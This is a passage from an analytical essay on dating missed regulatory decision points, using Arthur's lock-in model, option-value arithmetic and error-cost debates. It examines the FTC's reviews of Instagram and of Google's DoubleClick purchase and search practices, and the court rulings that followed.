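The second person should be given the same file and asked to show which of the four conditions failed. In this case they can use the argument from Meta's lawyers that Instagram in 2012 had few features, frequent outages and trouble with spam, and that the claim it would have survived was only conjecture. Newstead (2024), in *Meta Files Motion for Summary Judgment in FTC Lawsuit*, adds that Meta faced fierce competition and that the purchase benefited consumers. The British authority also allowed the deal, and the FTC's staff recommended closing the case. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), in *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta*, calls the later lawsuit "regulator's remorse".

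Zuckerberg's fears are weaker evidence than they seem. Boasberg noted in 2024 that companies protective of their dominance can overstate threats, so an executive's alarm is mainly useful as a clue to what a rival could do. He also found other evidence that Instagram was a threat, including its rapid growth and its plans to add video and messaging.

Boasberg ruled that the FTC did not have to prove that Instagram would have survived. Under American law, a monopolist that removes a rival bears the uncertainty about what the rival would have become. This is a sensible rule for a court, since otherwise a monopolist could destroy the evidence against it by buying a rival early enough. A historian has no such rule and has to leave open whether Instagram would have survived.

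A limited claim survives these objections. In August 2012, the FTC had the authority to demand more evidence and good reason to want it, but it closed the review with a fairly small set of documents. In the terms used for the forty medical practices, the agency noticed the issue and declined to act. It is uncertain whether acting would have changed much.

### Why Meta won in 2025

Boasberg did not decide whether the 2012 purchase was harmful. The FTC sued under a statute that allows an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. He read this to mean that the FTC had to prove Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial, since a past violation with lingering effects would not be enough.

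The FTC argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small network called MeWe, because people used these apps to keep up with friends. Boasberg found that this no longer described how people used them. By 2025, Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They mostly watched videos, many of them short, TikTok-style clips from strangers. When Meta withheld these clips from some Instagram users as an experiment, the users who still had them spent almost 50 per cent more time on the app than those who did not.

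He therefore counted TikTok and YouTube as rivals, which brought Meta's share down to about 30 per cent. The FTC would still have lost if he had left YouTube out. Meta's share would then have been 54 per cent, down from an estimated 58 per cent in 2022, and he noted that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power in a company with less than 75 per cent.

The FTC announced an appeal in January 2026. According to Koenig's *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026), its main argument is that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued in 2020. More than two dozen state attorneys general supported the appeal in June (Law360, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). Meta filed its response in August, and the appeal was still pending in October, when MediaPost published *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*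 (2026).

### How the end date changes the verdict

The same argument about dates affects any historical judgement of the FTC's review.

| End date | Situation | Was August 2012 a missed decision point? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Facebook owns a small app that makes no money | There seems to be little to explain |
| December 2020 | Facebook has owned Instagram for eight years, and apps for keeping up with friends may still be a separate market | Plausibly, if stopping the purchase would have kept Instagram independent |
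| November 2025 | Meta has about 30 per cent of a market that includes TikTok and YouTube | Not if the outcome is a lasting monopoly, because a court has found that there isn't one |

Boasberg allowed for the possibility in the table's middle row. He wrote that apps for keeping up with friends "may have been a market unto themselves" in 2012 or 2020 but no longer were, in a passage quoted in Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*.

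The court's 2025 ruling does not show that the FTC decided well in 2012, and treating it as proof would also be hindsight bias, in the commissioners' favour. TikTok did not arrive in the United States until 2018, and no commissioner could have counted on it. If it later limited the damage from a weak review, the agency was lucky.

A late end date can also hide what happened earlier. Even if Meta's power had faded by 2025, people may have had fewer choices and seen more advertising for several years before that. A researcher who cares about those years should study the whole period from 2012 to 2020, and should choose that period before looking at the market shares. Anyone who already knows the figures can pick an end date that gives the verdict they prefer.

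## Working out when acting was still cheap

A decision point ends when changing the outcome has become too difficult for anyone with authority. In the example of the forty medical practices, the end year of 2018 was made up. In a real case, a researcher has to estimate the end year by working out how fast a lead becomes permanent. The researcher also has to judge whether acting earlier would have been sensible, since the technology might have turned out to be harmless.

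### How a small lead becomes permanent

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) sets out an early version of a model that Arthur published in a journal in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more useful to everyone as more people adopt it.

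Take a user who would value B at 12 and A at 10 if nobody else used either, a preference gap of 2. Each existing user adds 0.1 to a technology's value. If A has 60 users and B has 35, A is worth 10 + 6 = 16 to the newcomer and B is worth 12 + 3.5 = 15.5. The newcomer picks A despite preferring B. In general, this happens once

A's lead > preference gap / benefit per extra user = 2 / 0.1 = 20

Beyond that point every new user chooses A, so A's lead can only grow. If the users who prefer A have the same preference gap, B takes over in the same way once it is 20 ahead.

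Until one side leads by 20, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, as if decided by a coin toss. From a level start, one side reaches 20 after an average of 20 × 20 = 400 users. A's chance of winning rises in a straight line from zero when it is 20 behind to certainty when it is 20 ahead, so a lead of 10 already gives it a 75 per cent chance. (Strictly, a user is indifferent at a lead of exactly 20 and switches at 21, which would change these figures to 441 users and 74 per cent.) At a lead of 10, the market is still an average of 300 users away from locking in, and an official would see newcomers choosing both technologies even though A is already likely to win.

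The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly how the cost of acting rises. Suppose a public body wants to erase A's lead by paying newcomers to choose B. When A leads by 10, the next ten users have to choose B. About half would do so anyway, and the others need between 2 and 3 each, so the total is about 13. When A leads by 120, the next 120 users have to choose B, and at first even those who prefer B need 10 each, so the total is about 735. Removing a lead twelve times as large therefore costs more than fifty times as much.

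Arthur drew a similar conclusion about policy. Where a technology improves with use, a government that clearly prefers one option should tilt the market towards it at the outset, because after lock-in a small subsidy does nothing and a large one may drive out the other technology. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, report simulations that support this. Changing the strength of the network effects, even by orders of magnitude, usually left the winner in place. When they forced a change, the market tended to lock in to the rival, and only a large enough market returned to a balance. They argue that escaping from lock-in takes a third force besides the market and the technology, such as political decisions.

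These results depend on strong assumptions. Users must choose a technology when they arrive, and they never switch. They know what each technology is worth to them now but take no account of who might join later. The benefit of each extra user never diminishes. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price, pay to make it the default or buy the other one.

Relaxing the assumptions can make lock-in less likely or more likely. Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if the benefits of popularity level off, and that a standard can win sooner because people expect it to win. The two thresholds can also differ. If users who prefer A have a preference gap of 4 instead of 2, B needs a lead of 40 while A still needs 20, and A wins two times in three when they start even.

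The model leaves out owners, which matters most for companies such as Google, Apple and Amazon. In the model, chance decides who gets to 20 first, but a company with money can buy its way there through low prices or pre-installation. A historian of a real market therefore has more decisions to look for than the model contains.

### The QWERTY dispute

In this model, the winning technology may be worse than the losing one. Economists have debated whether this happens in practice, mainly using the example of the typewriter keyboard.

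In Arthur's account, the inventor Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that an alphabetical layout made his machine jam, so he rearranged the letters. Remington's factory in New York built about a thousand machines with the new layout, QWERTY. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it. The Dvorak layout appeared in 1932 and was reportedly 35 per cent faster, but few people switched to it. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, made the keyboard the standard example of lock-in to an inferior technology, arguing that competition had pushed the industry into settling too early on the wrong system.

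Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the records of typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) presented the sceptics' case to a wider public. It accepts the uncontroversial claim that the past influences the future, but rejects the stronger claim that people get stuck with choices that no longer suit them.

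A simple calculation supports the sceptics. If Dvorak really were 35 per cent faster, an employer who lost a month of a typist's work to retraining would recover it in about three months. A large office could also have retrained its own staff without waiting for others. If the advantage was real, it's hard to see why so few employers tried this, although typists trained on Dvorak might have found it harder to change jobs.

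In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up laboratory markets to see how often people stay with an inferior product, and found no cases. They concluded, in a passage quoted in *Battle of the Keys* (2021), that inferior lock-in is more a worry for theorists than a problem in real markets. The experiment is useful evidence about coordination, but its participants didn't face the work that can come with switching, such as moving ten years of patient records.

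David rejected the critics' arguments in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism*. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001) reviews both sides of the debate. A later study, *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), found that the layout solved a serious but temporary problem about as well as its designers could have managed in 1873. On that view, Sholes made no mistake, and the open question is whether anyone should have reconsidered the layout after the problem had gone.

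QWERTY is therefore poor evidence that markets often lock in bad technology, though some accounts of the model, including *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, still present it as an established case. The dispute matters less for infrastructural power, because a company can gain power over its users by offering the best product available, and may raise its prices or change its rules only after they can no longer leave. Nobody owns the QWERTY layout, so nobody gained power over typists when it spread. Depending on supplier A could have harmed the practices even if A had the best booking program in 2013, and evidence that they were stuck with A would not show that they would have been better off with B.

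### What it is worth paying to keep a choice open

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as clearing a forest. A government that keeps the forest for now can still clear it later, but one that clears it today cannot undo the decision after learning what the forest was worth. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the advantage of keeping it as the gain from delaying an irreversible commitment until better information arrives. This gain, often called *option value*, is zero if no new information is coming.

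Dependence on a new technology grows while people wait to understand it, and it can be irreversible. This weakens the argument, often made against early regulation, that waiting keeps options open. The OECD makes the same point about climate change, where a government must weigh the risk of wasting money it cannot recover against the risk of permanent warming. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that reversibility is a matter of degree and that delay sometimes means missing a crucial opportunity.

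Suppose a health authority is unsure whether dependence on supplier A will prove harmful. Acting now costs 10 and prevents the harm. If the authority waits and harm appears, the total cost is 80, made up of 30 for late action and 50 for damage that late action cannot undo. The authority could also take an *option-preserving action*, a cheap measure that keeps later intervention possible without settling the matter now. For example, it could spend 2 now to require exportable records, then another 10 to move the practices if harm appears. If p is the probability of harm, the expected costs are 10 for acting now, 80p for waiting and 2 + 10p for the option-preserving action.

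| Chance of harm | Act now | Wait | Keep the option open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 12.5% | 10 | 10 | 3.25 |
| 30% | 10 | 24 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 72 | 11 |

If the authority could only act now or wait, waiting would be better when the chance of harm is below 12.5 per cent. But the option-preserving action, exportable records, beats both when the chance is between about 3 and 80 per cent. The authority therefore needs only a very rough forecast. Two officials who put the chance of harm at 10 and 60 per cent would disagree about whether to act now or wait, but both should want exportable records.

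The result is more sensitive to some inputs than to others. If late action left only 10 in damage instead of 50, waiting would cost less than acting now as long as the chance of harm was below 25 per cent, and the option-preserving action would be worthwhile only once that chance reached about 7 per cent. If the only change were that the option-preserving action cost more than 8.75 instead of 2, it would not be the cheapest choice at any probability.

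Its reliability matters even more. If the exported records are usable only half the time, and the authority pays the full 80 when they are not, the expected cost becomes 2 + 45p. The range of p in which the measure is best then shrinks from 3–80 per cent to about 6–18 per cent. An authority that accepts printed pages as an export has paid for an option it may be unable to use. The authority also needs to discover the harm in time to use the records.

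This calculation partly answers Croy's complaint that nobody can say how much flexibility is worth. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, it is worth up to 7 to the authority, since 7 plus the expected 3 for moving later equals the 10 for acting now. But the calculation requires a probability, which may be little more than a guess early in a technology's life. Evidence from real cases is sparse. OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but option value mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. A better estimate of the damage may also be more useful for technologies than a more elaborate decision tree.

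A historian has to use the probability that was reasonable at the time. If p is set at 100 per cent because the harm later occurred, acting now costs 10, keeping the option open costs 12 and waiting costs 80. Drastic early action then looks best, even if the authority's evidence supported only the cheap measure.

### Would the problem have solved itself?

The example assumes that dependence stays harmful until somebody acts. In "The Limits of Antitrust" (1984), Frank Easterbrook, an American antitrust scholar who later became a judge, argued that courts should expect the opposite. He wanted the law to minimise the total of three costs, which Truth on the Market's *'The Limits of Antitrust' by Frank Easterbrook* lists as harmful practices that escape condemnation, useful practices that courts condemn or deter, and the expense of the legal system. He reasoned that a monopolist's high prices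 attract competitors, so a court's mistake in its favour corrects itself. A ruling that wrongly condemns a useful practice can last much longer and discourage useful conduct by other companies. Hovenkamp's *Antitrust Error Costs* summarises the argument as a claim that wrongful intervention costs more than wrongful inaction.

In the health authority example, Easterbrook's argument would lower the cost of waiting and raise the cost of acting. Suppose A's dominance would fade by itself, so that waiting costs 20 if the dependence proves harmful, and that drastic action against a harmless supplier does another 30 in lasting damage. Waiting now beats drastic action up to an 80 per cent chance of harm, compared with 12.5 per cent before. The cheap measure is still the best choice between 20 and 95 per cent, provided it doesn't become a costly mistake itself. So the argument from error costs is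 much stronger against breaking up a company than against asking it for exportable records.

Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, accepts the framework but disputes the factual claims that Easterbrook's followers bring to it. Two of them, David Evans and Jorge Padilla, had listed companies whose near-monopolies eroded, including General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox. Baker replies that most of these companies stayed dominant for decades. Easterbrook himself conceded that the "long run may be a long time coming". For a historian, both readings of the list can be right, because the dominance did end, but only after a generation of customers had lived with it.

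Baker also points out that dominant companies can block the competitors expected to correct the problem. Microsoft protected Windows by excluding internet browsers and the Java programming language, which might have made it easier for people to use other operating systems. Decades earlier, the *Lorain Journal*, an Ohio newspaper, impeded a new radio station that threatened its monopoly. Baker also cites a study of 81 international cartels, which are groups of competitors that secretly agree on prices. They lasted more than eight years on average, even though antitrust enforcement ended 80 per cent of them. This is weaker evidence about technology platforms, because a single dominant company doesn't have to keep several members from cheating on one another, as a cartel does.

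Network effects make the market self-correction Easterbrook describes even less reliable. In Arthur's model, once A leads by 120, a newcomer who prefers B still gets 10 more from choosing A. If A had an owner, the owner could charge almost 10 more than the price of B and still win that customer. High prices would then attract competitors who could not win anyone over. Markets can still change when a different kind of product enters from outside, as Meta's did when TikTok arrived.

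Easterbrook has a better case on how long legal mistakes can last. Baker counts the idea that bad precedents outlive market power among the errors of antitrust conservatives, but his own history includes a possible counterexample. In 1911 the Supreme Court banned manufacturers from setting minimum resale prices, whatever the circumstances, and it abandoned the rule only in 2007. If the rule was a mistake, as the majority in 2007 believed, it lasted 96 years. Easterbrook's argument is about judges, however, and leaves out that legislators and regulators can give a rule an expiry date or schedule a review.

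Thomas Lambert, in a submission to the House Judiciary Committee, accepts Easterbrook's aim of minimising the total cost of errors and decisions, but doubts that wrongful convictions are always worse than wrongful acquittals. Carlton (2023) adds that the cost of an error depends on how much market power already exists. These points make a general presumption against acting hard to defend. For each technology, a researcher has to estimate how long the dominance was likely to last and how long a mistaken remedy would have lasted.

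### Measures that date a closing window

Nobody can observe Arthur's threshold in a real market, because nobody knows the exact preference gap or the benefit of each extra user. A researcher can instead track several measures year by year and look for when they changed.

Market share is the most familiar of these, but it can mislead when it covers all users. In the model, if A reaches a lead of 20 at the 400th user, it has 210 users and B has 190. A's share is only 52.5 per cent, but the market has already locked in. After another 400 users, all of whom choose A, its share is 76 per cent. Anyone who waited for A's share to look like a monopoly would act several hundred users too late. A's share of new users gives an earlier warning, because it jumps from about half to 100 per cent at lock-in. In a real market the jump would be less abrupt, since people's preferences vary more.

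| Measure | What suggests that the window is closing | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share, among new users and among all users | New users choose the leader whatever they would otherwise prefer | The product may simply be better, or the market definition may be too narrow |
| Switching rate, the proportion of users who move to another supplier each year | Few leave even after a price rise or a serious failure | Satisfied users also stay |
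| Use of several suppliers at once | Users who had two suppliers drop one | A second contract may carry almost none of the work |
| Price paid for defaults | The leader pays more each year and fewer rivals can match it | A rising price may also mean that rivals are bidding hard |

The switching rate is most informative when users have a reason to leave. If two of the forty practices change supplier in an ordinary year, the other thirty-eight may like A or may be trapped. If A then raises its price by a third and still only two leave, being trapped becomes the more likely explanation. Records of failed attempts to switch also help, such as one showing that a practice asked for a quotation, saw the cost of moving its data and gave up.

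People who use several suppliers fall outside Arthur's model, in which everyone makes one permanent choice. A practice that already runs both A and B can gradually move its work from one to the other, so a market can be fairly easy to change even when one company has a very high share. The researcher should ask how much work goes through the second supplier and whether that supplier could take over the rest.

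Payments for defaults are useful because they put a price on users' reluctance to change. If supplier A pays a computer maker €300 for each machine that comes with A's program installed, A must expect the default position to bring in more than that, or to deny a rival at least as much. The contract's start and end dates can also show when a competitor next had a chance to bid.

None of these measures has a threshold that works for every technology. They are most convincing when several change within the same few years and one change helps explain another, as when a new default contract is followed by a rise in the share of new users. When the measures point to different years, a range is better than a single year for the end of the decision point.

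Some of the figures will have been secret at the time. A default payment that was revealed in court ten years later can still help a researcher establish when acting was cheap, even if it doesn't belong in the as-of-date file.

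## Search engines: Google from 2007 to 2026

Google built up its lead in search gradually, but American officials twice had to make a formal decision about it. In December 2007, the FTC allowed Google to buy DoubleClick, an advertising technology company. From June 2011 to January 2013, it investigated how Google ran and distributed its search engine, then decided not to sue. Federal judges have since ruled that Google illegally maintained monopolies in search and in advertising tools. Both decisions look like obvious mistakes in hindsight, but given what the commissioners could have known at the time, the case against the 2013 decision is much stronger than the case against the 2007 one.

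### DoubleClick, December 2007

When somebody opens a news site, software chooses which advertisements to show and records who saw them. DoubleClick sold this software, known as an ad server, to websites and advertisers. Google sold ads beside its own search results and placed ads on other companies' sites through a service called AdSense. Google offered $3.1 billion to buy DoubleClick.

After an eight-month investigation, the commissioners voted 4–1 to allow the purchase. The FTC said the two companies did not compete directly. Google was developing its own ad server, but competition among ad servers was already vigorous, so losing one possible entrant would matter little. DoubleClick also lacked, in its view, the market power that Google would have needed to shut rivals out of ad placement. Many people had objected on privacy grounds, but the majority thought it had no legal authority to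 impose conditions for that reason. It promised to "closely watch these markets" and to act quickly if Google broke the law.

The fifth commissioner disagreed about where the market was heading. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, Harbour (2007) argued that online advertising had strong network effects that worked through data. Every search gave Google more data, which it used to improve its results and match ads to users. Better results attracted more searches, and more searches attracted more advertisers. In October 2007, Google handled 58.5 per cent of American searches and Yahoo 22.9 per cent. Harbour also cited a study of the three largest search engines, in which Google showed 60 per cent of the ads but collected 76 per cent of the revenue. On those figures, Google earned about twice as much per ad as the other two.

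DoubleClick had its own data about which websites people visited. Companies worried about the purchase had told the FTC how Google could combine this with its search data. Both firms placed a small identifying file, a cookie, on a user's computer, and both could see the computer's internet address. If someone used the same address to search on Google and to visit a site with DoubleClick ads, the merged company could match the two cookies, and the match would hold even after the address changed. Google could then tell whether a person who typed "apple" had been reading about cooking or about computers.

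Harbour predicted that the purchase would probably "tip" two markets in Google's favour, search advertising and display advertising (the banners and images on other websites). She thought the FTC could have kept investigating, using legal orders to obtain evidence, while the European Commission finished its own review, and that the FTC could also have asked for binding commitments. In a footnote, she suggested a firewall to keep the two datasets apart for some period, with audits and careful drafting to stop the company from getting round it.

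That footnote is good evidence that the commissioners had a real alternative, since Harbour wrote it before the decision took effect. They could have secured a firewall through a consent order, a settlement that binds a company without a trial. Whether they had the authority to do so depended on how they read the evidence. The majority believed it could impose conditions only to prevent harm to competition, and it had found no such harm. Harbour thought the combined data was itself a competition problem.

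Blocking the purchase would have required a confident forecast, and Harbour admitted that her questions about future competition would be hard to answer even with complete information about the companies' plans. But the companies had already told the FTC that they did not intend to merge the datasets. A firewall would have held them to that, and would have restricted them little if they meant it. Harbour doubted that they meant it, and asked why Google would pay billions for DoubleClick if it was not going to combine the data.

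It is much harder to show that a firewall would have changed the outcome. Google's share of American searches grew to 66.7 per cent by 2012, but the court that later ruled against it blamed contracts that made Google the default search engine. In 2025 another judge, Leonie Brinkema, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised some advertising tools, including the ad servers that websites use, which had been DoubleClick's business. This fits Harbour's forecast better, although Google did not take over display advertising as a whole, because social networks became large sellers of it. A firewall between search data and browsing data would not have stopped Google from favouring its own services inside its advertising tools. The European Commission also saw no need for a firewall and cleared the purchase without conditions in March 2008.

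The FTC therefore had a decision point on the data in 2007. The commissioners knew about the issue and declined an easy measure to address it. There is little reason to think the measure would have kept Google from dominating search.

### What the FTC's lawyers wanted to do in 2012

The FTC gathered far more evidence in its second investigation. The commissioners authorised legal orders for documents on 3 June 2011. Over the next fourteen months, the staff interviewed dozens of companies, questioned Google's executives and employees in 17 formal hearings, and received 9.5 million pages, of which they read only a small part. On 8 August 2012, the agency's competition lawyers and its economists sent the commissioners separate memos.

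The public learned what was in the memos when the *Wall Street Journal* obtained every other page of the lawyers' memo in 2015 and Politico published 312 pages of staff papers in 2021. Dan Luu, a software engineer who has worked at Google and on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, has since published long notes on the memos. He is scathing about the economists but also finds places where the lawyers claimed more than their evidence supported.

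In the August memo, the lawyers at the FTC (2012) recommended a complaint against Google. They wanted to sue over three practices:

- **Copying content.** Google took reviews from sites such as Yelp and displayed them in its own local listings. When Yelp objected, Google told it that the only way out was to disappear from Google's search results altogether. Google claimed that this was a technical necessity, but it removed the reviews soon after Yelp sent a formal legal demand.
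- **Restricting advertisers' tools.** Google's terms prevented outside software from copying an advertiser's campaign from Google to another search engine. Amazon and eBay could build their own tools, but medium-sized advertisers could not afford to.
- **Exclusive deals with websites.** Many sites show search results and ads that a search engine supplies. Google's ten largest partners accounted for almost 80 per cent of this traffic, and all their contracts gave Google either exclusivity or the best position on the page.

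The lawyers had unusually direct evidence on the second practice. A Google product manager wrote in 2007 that allowing such tools in Europe would "give a significant boost to our competitors". Edelman, who has consulted for Google's competitors, cites in *Beyond the FTC Memorandum* a 2006 Google document that described a plan to use the terms to "fight commoditization of search networks". In January 2010, Google co-founder Larry Page decided to keep the restrictions, at a meeting where nobody took notes "for obvious reasons".

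The complaint that had attracted the most attention was that Google ranked its own shopping and local pages above those of rivals. The lawyers called it a close call but did not recommend suing over it, because courts rarely punish a company for how it designs a product and Google had good evidence that users benefited.

In a supplementary memo, the FTC's lawyers examined Google's exclusive agreements with Apple and the four largest American phone carriers, which made Google the preinstalled search engine on their phones. According to Luu, the lawyers wanted to negotiate a consent order ending the exclusivity. Manne and Auer (2021), in *The FTC Did Not ‘Fumble the Future’ in Its Google Search Investigation*, follow Politico in describing this as advice to sue. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since a company usually accepts such an order to avoid a lawsuit.

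| Practice | Lawyers | Economists | Result in January 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking its own services above rivals' | Close call, but don't sue | Don't sue | No action |
| Copying rivals' content | Sue | Real concerns, but too little evidence of harm | A promise from Google |
| Restricting advertisers' tools | Sue | Don't sue | A promise from Google |
| Exclusive deals with websites | Sue | Don't sue | No action |
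| Exclusive default deals on phones | End them, by consent order if possible | Leave them alone | No action |

### Where the economists disagreed

The two staffs had access to the same companies and documents, but they described almost different industries.

The lawyers used Google's internal figures, which showed mobile devices' share of its searches rising from 9.5 per cent to 17.3 per cent in about a year. Google and Microsoft both predicted in documents that mobile searches would soon outnumber searches on computers. The economists put mobile at 8 per cent and treated it as a minor part of the market, but added that this was "changing rapidly".

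Simple arithmetic would have shown how rapidly mobile search was growing. When mobile's share was 9.5 per cent, there was roughly one mobile search for every ten on computers, and at 17.3 per cent there were roughly two. If that ratio had kept doubling every year, mobile's share would have reached 29 per cent after one more year, 45 per cent after two and 62 per cent after three. Growth might have slowed, but a lawsuit filed in 2013 would have taken years, and mobile would have become important in that time unless its growth had almost stopped. Luu found no sign in the published memos that any senior official tried to work out which staff had the right figure.

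The economists also thought that defaults hardly mattered. They wrote that changing the search engine on a phone took "a few taps" and called the switching costs "trivial". On computers, 73 per cent of searches came from people who went directly to a search engine's site, and Microsoft's engine was already the default on 70 per cent of new PCs. The lawyers replied by citing a Google manager, who had written that without exclusive terms, Bing or Yahoo could "steal away our Android search distribution at any time".

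Ken Heyer, a senior FTC economist who mostly agreed with his colleagues, suggested settling this by finding out what Google paid to be the default. He reasoned that Google would not pay much if the position brought little advantage. A rough answer had been public for months. In March 2012, MacRumors' *Apple Subpoenaed for Details on iOS Search Deal in Google Antitrust Investigation* (2012) reported that Google had paid Apple $1 billion the year before, and that the FTC had ordered Apple to hand over the agreements. Search Engine Land's *US Subpoenas Apple For Details About Default iOS Google Search Deal* added an analyst's estimate that Google had earned just over $1.3 billion from the position. If both figures were right, Google was giving Apple about three-quarters of that revenue.

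Both reports belong in the as-of-date file for January 2013. They contradict the claim that defaults were worth almost nothing. But they don't show that the payments were illegal, since competing bids from Microsoft may explain why Google paid so much.

The staffs also disagreed about how strong Google's rivals were. The economists noted that Microsoft and Yahoo had together held a steady 30 per cent of searches for four years, and that about 80 per cent of people used a search engine other than Google in a given month. The second figure includes people who used Bing once and Google a thousand times. By then Yahoo had handed its search technology over to Bing, and Microsoft was losing about $2 billion a year on Bing. On phones, the economists expected competition from BlackBerry and Windows, although BlackBerry's market share had fallen from about 14 to 6 per cent during the investigation.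 Creighton, arguing for Google, went further and told a Senate committee in written answers that Google's share was far below 50 per cent if specialised search sites counted as competitors.

The lawyers had a better test of whether customers could leave, because Google had in effect raised its price. Between early 2009 and early 2010, it cut partner websites' share of advertising revenue from 80.4 to 74 per cent. The sites lost about 8 per cent of their income from each ad, but none thought this was reason enough to move to Bing. Amazon reported that Bing's ads earned about half as much as Google's. If Google's ads brought in $100, a site kept $74. Bing's would have brought in about $50, so the site would have earned less by moving even if Microsoft had let it keep everything.

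This could mean that Google simply had the better product, but the lawyers thought that part of the gap came from its size. Google's former head of search quality, Udi Manber, had made a similar point in 2009, writing that Microsoft's search engine would improve significantly if it had Google's traffic, and that Google's would get much worse with Microsoft's.

### The decision to close the case

The commissioners closed the search investigation in January 2013 without suing. Google promised to let websites keep their content out of its specialised services and to drop the restrictions on advertisers' tools. These promises were close to what the lawyers had wanted on those two points, but no formal order enforced them. Google promised nothing about its exclusive deals with websites or its default contracts on phones.

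The senior officials who advised the commissioners had mostly sided with the economists. Howard Shelanski, who ran the economics bureau, supported the lawyers only on copied content. The general counsel, Willard Tom, wrote that "this may be a good case" but that it would be a novel one.

After part of the lawyers' memo became public, *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioners Julie Brill and Maureen Ohlhausen* defended the decision, saying that all five commissioners had found no legal basis for action on search. It added that this matched the advice of the FTC's lawyers and economists. Lipscomb (2021), Google's director of competition law, likewise wrote in *The 2012 FTC staff papers* that every section of the FTC had recommended against a case over the design of the search engine.

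Both statements are accurate about how Google ranked its results, but the lawyers had recommended suing over three other practices. Lipscomb also claims that the FTC "and its staff" looked at the Apple and Android agreements and declined to challenge them. That is true of the commissioners but not of the lawyers, who wanted to end the exclusivity.

### The case for the defence

Manne and Auer argue that the leaked memos do not show a blunder. They write that wrong predictions are normal in a fast-changing industry, so officials should choose a policy that does little damage if they turn out to be wrong. Heyer had taken this approach, stressing how hard it is to predict the future. He wanted a clear account of how Google's conduct hurt consumers and a remedy likely to do more good than harm, and he thought the FTC had neither.

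Manne and Auer are right that the lawyers made mistakes too. The clearest was predicting that most newer kinds of online advertising, including ads that follow people from site to site, had "only limited potential for growth". Manne and Auer attribute this prediction to the economists, but Luu's notes place it in the lawyers' memo, which strengthens the case that the lawyers erred. The lawyers also overstated how much some sites depended on Google. They reported that 92 per cent of Yelp's users came from Google, but this left out Yelp's mobile app, where 40 per cent of its searches took place. The economists' estimate of 10 to 20 per cent was for specialised search sites in general, so it can't be compared with the Yelp figure.

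Some of their other examples now look weak. They wrote in 2021 that the lawyers had failed to foresee serious competition from voice assistants, and that DuckDuckGo and Bing had shown that new search engines could attract users. Four years later, a court found that no rival had taken market share from Google.

The evidence of harm was also weak in places. The lawyers told the commissioners that Google could point to "speculative long-run harm". They had found that Google's phone partners had little interest in leaving, and that carriers would probably have chosen Google even without exclusive contracts. Manne and Auer add that companies compete hard for exclusive contracts and that Google's payments helped make phones cheaper.

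Heyer's doubts about remedies apply more to some proposals than others. Nobody had a good way to redesign Google's results page by court order, and similar European attempts later achieved little. Removing a contract clause is simpler. The lawyers wrote that Google could delete the restrictions on advertisers' tools "instantly", with no effect on how its system worked, and Google had already dropped one preferential clause from its standard website contract in May 2012, after FTC staff asked an executive about it. The commissioners could have asked for similar changes to the phone contracts without knowing whether mobile would reach 30 or 60 per cent of searches.

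### Would acting in 2013 have changed anything?

By January 2013, the first three conditions for a decision point were met. The lawyers had proposed a specific measure, the FTC had the power to negotiate a consent order or sue, and its files contained Google's own figures on the growth of mobile search. The fourth is uncertain, as it was in 2007, but this time the proposed measure targeted the contracts that a court later found illegal.

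A full lawsuit might have come too late. The government's later case took nearly five years from filing to remedies, and at that pace a suit filed in January 2013 would have produced remedies near the end of 2017. Luu thought Bing could have competed seriously with enough investment, but thinks Microsoft would have cut its spending on Bing well before then. Luu's best guess is that an FTC case would have ended in a small fine or a weak order. Luu also says that in 2012 the right answer to whether to sue would have seemed to be "probably not".

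A stronger remedy might have worked better if it had come early. After a complaint by the Russian search company Yandex, Google agreed to show Android users in Russia a *choice screen*, which asks people to pick a search engine instead of giving them a default. Yandex then had a share in the high thirties and later overtook Google. The European Union required a similar screen in 2018, when Bing, Google's nearest rival there, had a share of about 3.6 per cent, and little changed.

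In 2012 Bing and Yahoo had a combined share of about 30 per cent, which put them closer to Yandex's position than to Bing's in Europe six years later. The comparison has limits, since American websites considered Bing's ads clearly inferior and the FTC's lawyers had not proposed a choice screen. A choice screen would also have hurt Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which got most of its income from Google's payments for default status. Still, the Yandex and European cases suggest that a choice screen can work while a rival is strong and fail once it is weak, which is a reason to think that the chance to act was shrinking.

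### What happened while nobody sued

Google's spending on defaults grew substantially. Luu cites evidence from the later trial that Google spent $26.3 billion in 2021 to keep its default status. This can't be compared directly with the $1 billion that Apple reportedly received for 2011, because the two figures may not cover the same partners. By 2020, roughly half of all Google searches came through paid defaults.

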